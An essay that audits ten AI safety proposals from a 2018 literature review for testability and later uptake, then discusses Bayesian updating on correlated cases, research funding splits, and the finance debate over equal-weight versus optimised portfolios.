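*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys proposals for making human-level or more capable AI safe. It can serve as the dated list, with its date, 22 May 2018, as the cut-off. The ideas to draw are the first ten distinct methods in its section on safe designs, skipping problems, criticisms and variants of a method already chosen.

An idea counts as testable if someone could have run a meaningful version of it, even a small simulation, on an AI system that existed in May 2018. The grade depends mainly on whether people later used or developed the idea. A search for later work found an outcome for only six of the ten ideas.

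| Idea | Testable in May 2018? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inverse reinforcement learning: work out a person's goals from their actions | Yes, and it had already taught an AI to fly helicopter stunts | Still a research topic in 2025 |
| 2. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: person and AI act together while the AI learns the person's goals | Yes, in small simulations | Still a research topic in 2026 |
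| 3. Human comparisons: people say which of two video clips shows better behaviour | Yes, on simulated agents | Standard practice |
| 4. Debate between AI systems | Barely, since no AI could argue well in words | Still a research topic in 2025 |
| 5. Working out the goals of people who reason with biases | Yes, in simple simulations | Untraced |
| 6. Learning values from stories | Probably, in simple settings | Untraced |
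| 7. Approval-directed agents: the AI takes the actions a person would approve of | Barely, beyond simple tasks | Still a research topic in 2025, as iterated amplification |
| 8. Cross-checking reward data from several sources | Yes, in simple simulations | Untraced |
| 9. Quantilization: choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one | Yes, in simple simulations | Untraced |
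| 10. Impact penalties: discourage the AI from changing its surroundings | Yes, in simple simulations, though nobody agreed how to measure impact | Further research by 2020 |

Learning from human comparisons is the only clear practical success. It became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) treats as the method newer techniques should beat.

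Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning developed slowly. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals for the person, and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* tried to scale the idea up to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reports that some existing algorithms for assistance games work well in experiments, but treats finding provably optimal ones as an open problem.

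*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) continued the research behind impact penalties. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a simulated test in which an agent must reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings. It reports some practical progress against side effects, but its example is a different method, which treats the goal people wrote down as incomplete.

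There is less evidence for inverse reinforcement learning, debate and approval-directed agents. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) names inverse reinforcement learning, debate and iterated amplification as example research topics. Iterated amplification grew out of a scheme, mentioned by Everitt and colleagues, for chaining approval-directed agents together. The taxonomy's author works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and warns that the list probably favours familiar areas. Researchers at that centre helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the author may be more likely than most to list related work.

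The outcomes also have a survivorship problem. A list of current topics tends to leave out abandoned ones, so it's unsurprising that all six traced ideas survived in some form. The four untraced ideas may include most of the failures, or a more thorough search might find good work on them.

### What ten cases can and cannot show

Eight of the ten ideas were testable in at least a simple form, and one of those eight became standard practice. Neither of the two that were barely testable did. This favours the lesson only slightly. If one of the ten ideas was going to succeed and testability made no difference, there was an 80% chance that it would be a testable one, compared with 100% if only testable ideas could succeed.

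The result is therefore at most 1.25 times as likely if testability matters as if it makes no difference. Someone who began 50% confident that testability matters should move to about 56% at most. Even that assumes none of the untraced ideas has become standard practice under another name.

Grading the ideas by survival gives the opposite impression. Both of the barely testable ideas were still research topics in 2025, while only four of the eight testable ones survived in any form. A critic of the lesson could choose survival as the measure, and a supporter could choose practical use.

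Ten cases can refute some sweeping claims. Debate shows that an idea can attract researchers for years even if nobody can test it properly at first. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shows that early experiments don't guarantee quick practical use. But the ten cases can't show that testable research usually does better, or by how much, and none of these outcomes shows whether an idea reduced risk.

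The first ten ideas in the survey also provide almost no evidence about agent foundations. Taking the first ten makes the selection rule easy to check, but they all come from the part about giving AI the right goals. Decision theory and the mathematics of self-reference appear later. The sample therefore leaves out the kind of work that people often use this lesson to argue against.

Auditing a different list could have changed the result. Taylor and colleagues had named eight research topics in 2016, including impact measures and "mild optimization", which covers quantilization. Training on human comparisons isn't one of the eight, so an audit of their list would have left out the clearest success in this audit.

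### Turning supporting cases into odds

A researcher with several supporting cases can estimate how much those cases should change a belief. As an invented example, suppose a lesson starts with a 10% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 9, perhaps because it came from a list of ten lessons of which only one is likely to be good. The researcher then finds five episodes that support it, each of which would double the odds on its own.

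If the episodes are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a 78% chance that the lesson is good.

Now suppose the five outcomes have a correlation of 0.6 because they all depended on the rise of language models. The earlier formula for correlated cases gives

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent episodes

Doubling the odds 1.5 times multiplies them by about 2.8. This makes the odds 2.8 to 9, so the chance that the lesson is good is only 24%.

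| Correlation | Five episodes are worth | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 32 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 19% |

This correction is a rule of thumb, because the formula for the effective number of episodes describes how much an average varies, and correlated outcomes can affect the odds in ways the formula does not account for.

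To see how far off the rule might be, suppose a good lesson is right about each episode 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, so that each success doubles the odds. There is a 60% chance that a single cause decided all five outcomes together, and a 40% chance that they were independent. That gives a correlation of 0.6. The chance of five successes is then

- for a good lesson, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.61
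- for a bad lesson, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.24

Five successes therefore multiply the odds by 2.5, slightly less than the 2.8 from the rule of thumb. If the episodes instead share a success rate that varies between periods (following a beta distribution with the same correlation), the multiplier is 3.1. The belief ends up between 22% and 26%, so the rule is good enough here, especially since the correlation is a guess.

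The correction matters when someone acts on the lesson. Someone who is 78% confident in it should expect its advice to be right 71% of the time. At 24% confidence, that falls to about half the time, no better than chance. A sixth success, unrelated to the other five, would raise confidence from 24% to 38% and expected accuracy to 55%.

### A form for the finished lesson

People often leave out a lesson's limits when they pass it on. Recording the lesson in a short written form makes this less likely. The form should give the lesson's scope, the examples it is based on, the writer's confidence in it, the strongest case against it, and what would make the writer abandon it.

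An overstated version of the audited lesson might read: "The history of alignment shows that research is a waste of time if you can't test it on current models." It names no cases, treats slow research as worthless, and leaves out what evidence could change the writer's mind.

A better version would be: "If two projects look about equally valuable, prefer the one whose main claim you can test on an existing model within a year." The rest of the form could read:

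| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Methods for training or monitoring AI built with known techniques. It doesn't cover theories about very different systems, or dangers that today's models can't display. |
| Cases behind it | Ten ideas from a survey dated May 2018, six of them traced. One testable idea became standard practice. Most of the outcomes depended on the rise of language models. No other lessons tried on these cases. |
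| Confidence | About 60% that following it leads to more useful work than ignoring it. Most of this comes from the argument that quick feedback exposes mistakes, and little from the ten cases. |
| Strongest counter-case | Debate was barely testable in 2018 but was still a research topic in 2025. |
| What would retire it | Draw twenty findings about current models at random. Retire the lesson if fewer than half still hold for the leading models three years later. |

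Another researcher might reasonably give 50% or 70%. Writing down a number still helps colleagues see whether they disagree about the cases or the argument.

The condition for retiring a lesson should be something that could plausibly happen. "If experiments turn out to be useless" is too extreme, because people will always learn something from experiments. The lesson assumes that findings about existing models will also apply to later ones, and the condition in the table tests that assumption.

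### How much a weak lesson should change

How confident someone needs to be depends on what they would lose by being wrong. If acting on a lesson gains *G* when it is good and loses *L* when it is bad, acting is worthwhile when the probability that it is good exceeds

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

A doctoral student choosing between two equally attractive projects might gain or lose about the same amount, so being more than 50% sure is enough. If a funder closes the last group working on some theory, its members may find other jobs and be hard to replace. A mistaken closure might then do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the funder would need to be more than 90% sure.

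Most funding decisions fall between these two. Suppose a funder has ten grants to divide between testable research and theory, and believes one is twice as productive as the other. Suppose also that the value of each line of work is its productivity times the square root of the number of grants it gets, so each additional grant adds less than the one before.

| Confidence that testable research is the better line | Best split (testable to theory) | Value of an equal split, compared with the best | Value of giving everything to testable research, compared with the best |
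|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.7 to 4.3 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 90% | 7.5 to 2.5 | 97% | 87% |
| 100% | 8 to 2 | 95% | 89% |

If the funder is 60% confident that testable research is twice as productive as theory, it should move less than one grant from theory to experiments. Even if the funder is certain, it should leave two grants for theory, because the first two theory grants do more good than the ninth and tenth grants for experiments.

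The square root is an assumption that won't always fit. If a theory group needs four people before it can do anything, giving it one grant is a waste. An individual researcher can't split a career 57% to 43% between two subjects and become an expert in both. But a researcher can use a weak lesson to choose between two close options, or to plan one project and then reconsider.

### What equal-share portfolios suggest

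In the invented example, a funder with a weak lesson lost almost nothing by ignoring it and dividing the money equally. Investors have long debated whether they, too, lose little by dividing their money equally.

Harry Markowitz introduced the standard theory of investment in 1952. It is a method for finding the combination of assets with the highest average return for a given amount of risk. The method requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with the return of every other asset. For 25 assets, that means estimating 350 numbers from past prices. The calculation then puts the most money into the assets whose estimates look best, which is partly a result of past luck. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market (2025)* repeats an older description of this as "error-maximizing".

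DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models with the rule of putting an equal share of the money into each asset. Across seven datasets, none of the models consistently beat equal shares when judged on later data. Using figures from the American stock market, they estimated that the standard method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

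Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived a formula that helps explain these figures. With many assets and a long history, the share of the ideal Sharpe ratio that an estimated portfolio achieves is approximately

√[(1 − *η*) ÷ (1 + *η* ÷ *S*²)]

Here *η* is the number of assets divided by the number of months of data, and *S* is the ideal monthly Sharpe ratio. Suppose the ideal annual ratio is 0.5, so *S*² is about 0.021. With 25 assets and ten years of data, *η* is 25 ÷ 120, or about 0.21, and the estimated portfolio achieves 27% of the ideal ratio. If equal shares achieve 85%, as Yuan and Zhou suppose, the estimated portfolio needs about 3,200 months of data to match them.

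*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and reached a similar conclusion. For a set of American industries, the standard method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when it could use the whole history in advance, but 0.06 when it had to rely on earlier data. Equal shares had a ratio of 0.22. On another dataset, the standard method did better, with a ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares. More strategies than in the original study beat equal shares on some datasets, but none did so on all of them.

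#### Objections from finance

Critics think the original comparison was unfair to the optimised portfolios. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* describes an objection by Kritzman, Page and Turkington to estimating future returns from only the last five or ten years. In February 2009, the American stock market's average return over the previous five years was negative, while bonds had returned about 3%. No sensible investor would have assumed this would continue. When Kritzman and his co-authors used longer histories, or plausible guesses, optimised portfolios did better than equal shares.

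Collins also mentions a 2018 study in favour of equal shares, in which Hsu and others found that most of the apparent advantage of optimised portfolios disappears after correcting for selective testing and publication. The debate remains open, and Collins doubts that historical data can settle it.

The two approaches can also be combined. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing equal shares with an estimated portfolio beat equal shares alone when there were few assets relative to the amount of data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) found that moving towards equal shares helped most over short periods, when estimates were very noisy, and that optimised portfolios could compete better over longer ones.

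#### How far this applies to research

Alignment researchers also have few independent cases and many things to estimate, so they can mistake luck for quality. Before a funder moves most of its money because of a lesson, someone should explain why that is likely to do better than dividing it equally among several credible approaches.

But investors have already priced shares, so a hopeless company's shares are cheap, while nobody has priced the research proposals a funder receives. Some proposals are worthless, so the funder has to reject the clearly bad ones before dividing the money. One project may also produce more value than all the others together, in which case finding it matters more than spreading the money evenly.

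Equal division also requires someone to decide what counts as one option. Collins asks whether a person with two bonds and three stocks has two kinds of asset or five. Similarly, a funder who lists theory, interpretability and human feedback would give theory a third of the money, but splitting interpretability into three approaches would reduce theory's share to a fifth. People can therefore get the answer they want by choosing the categories.

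Good results from equal shares aren't evidence that the options are equally good. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal shares can beat a portfolio built from estimates and still be far from the true best one. A funder who divides money equally should therefore keep looking for evidence that would justify a different split.

### The cost of too much caution

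With only two effective episodes to go on, a researcher who demands strong evidence for every lesson may reject all of them, good and bad. They would still have to choose a project, and would probably go by what their supervisor likes or what funders are paying for, which are guides that haven't passed a test either.

Caution about drawing lessons can favour whatever people already do. If a department requires ten independent cases before it moves one student from experiments to theory, it should also ask what evidence led it to assign the other nine to experiments. A department full of theorists should apply the same standard to its decision to assign students to theory.

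A lesson based on weak evidence is still useful for small decisions, though it would be a terrible reason to dissolve a research group. Over 20 choices between two equally attractive projects, a lesson that is right 55% of the time leads to 11 good choices on average instead of 10. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra effort if the researcher was going to make the choices anyway.

People can also rely on a lesson more as evidence for it accumulates. *MemTrial* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI systems that manage investments. The method tests whether the value a system assigns to past experiences predicts how much they help on new data, and it keeps the system's decisions tied to a cautious reference portfolio. A research group could start from its usual way of choosing projects, let a new lesson influence one choice in ten, and increase that share only if the lesson's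 predictions prove accurate.

Collins made a smaller adjustment to his own view. He had often told the story of equal shares beating Markowitz's method. After reading the objections, he decided to stop claiming that the 2009 study establishes a need for 500 years of data, and to say instead that equal shares did about as well under fairly limited assumptions. He still thinks equal shares can be a sound rule in an uncertain world, but he is slightly less sure of it.

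Small bets also produce the evidence a cautious researcher wants. Suppose a funder gives one extra grant to testable research because of the lesson, and records the reason, the rejected alternative and the expected result. Even if the project fails, people will have a new case to study in five years, with a dated record of the decision.
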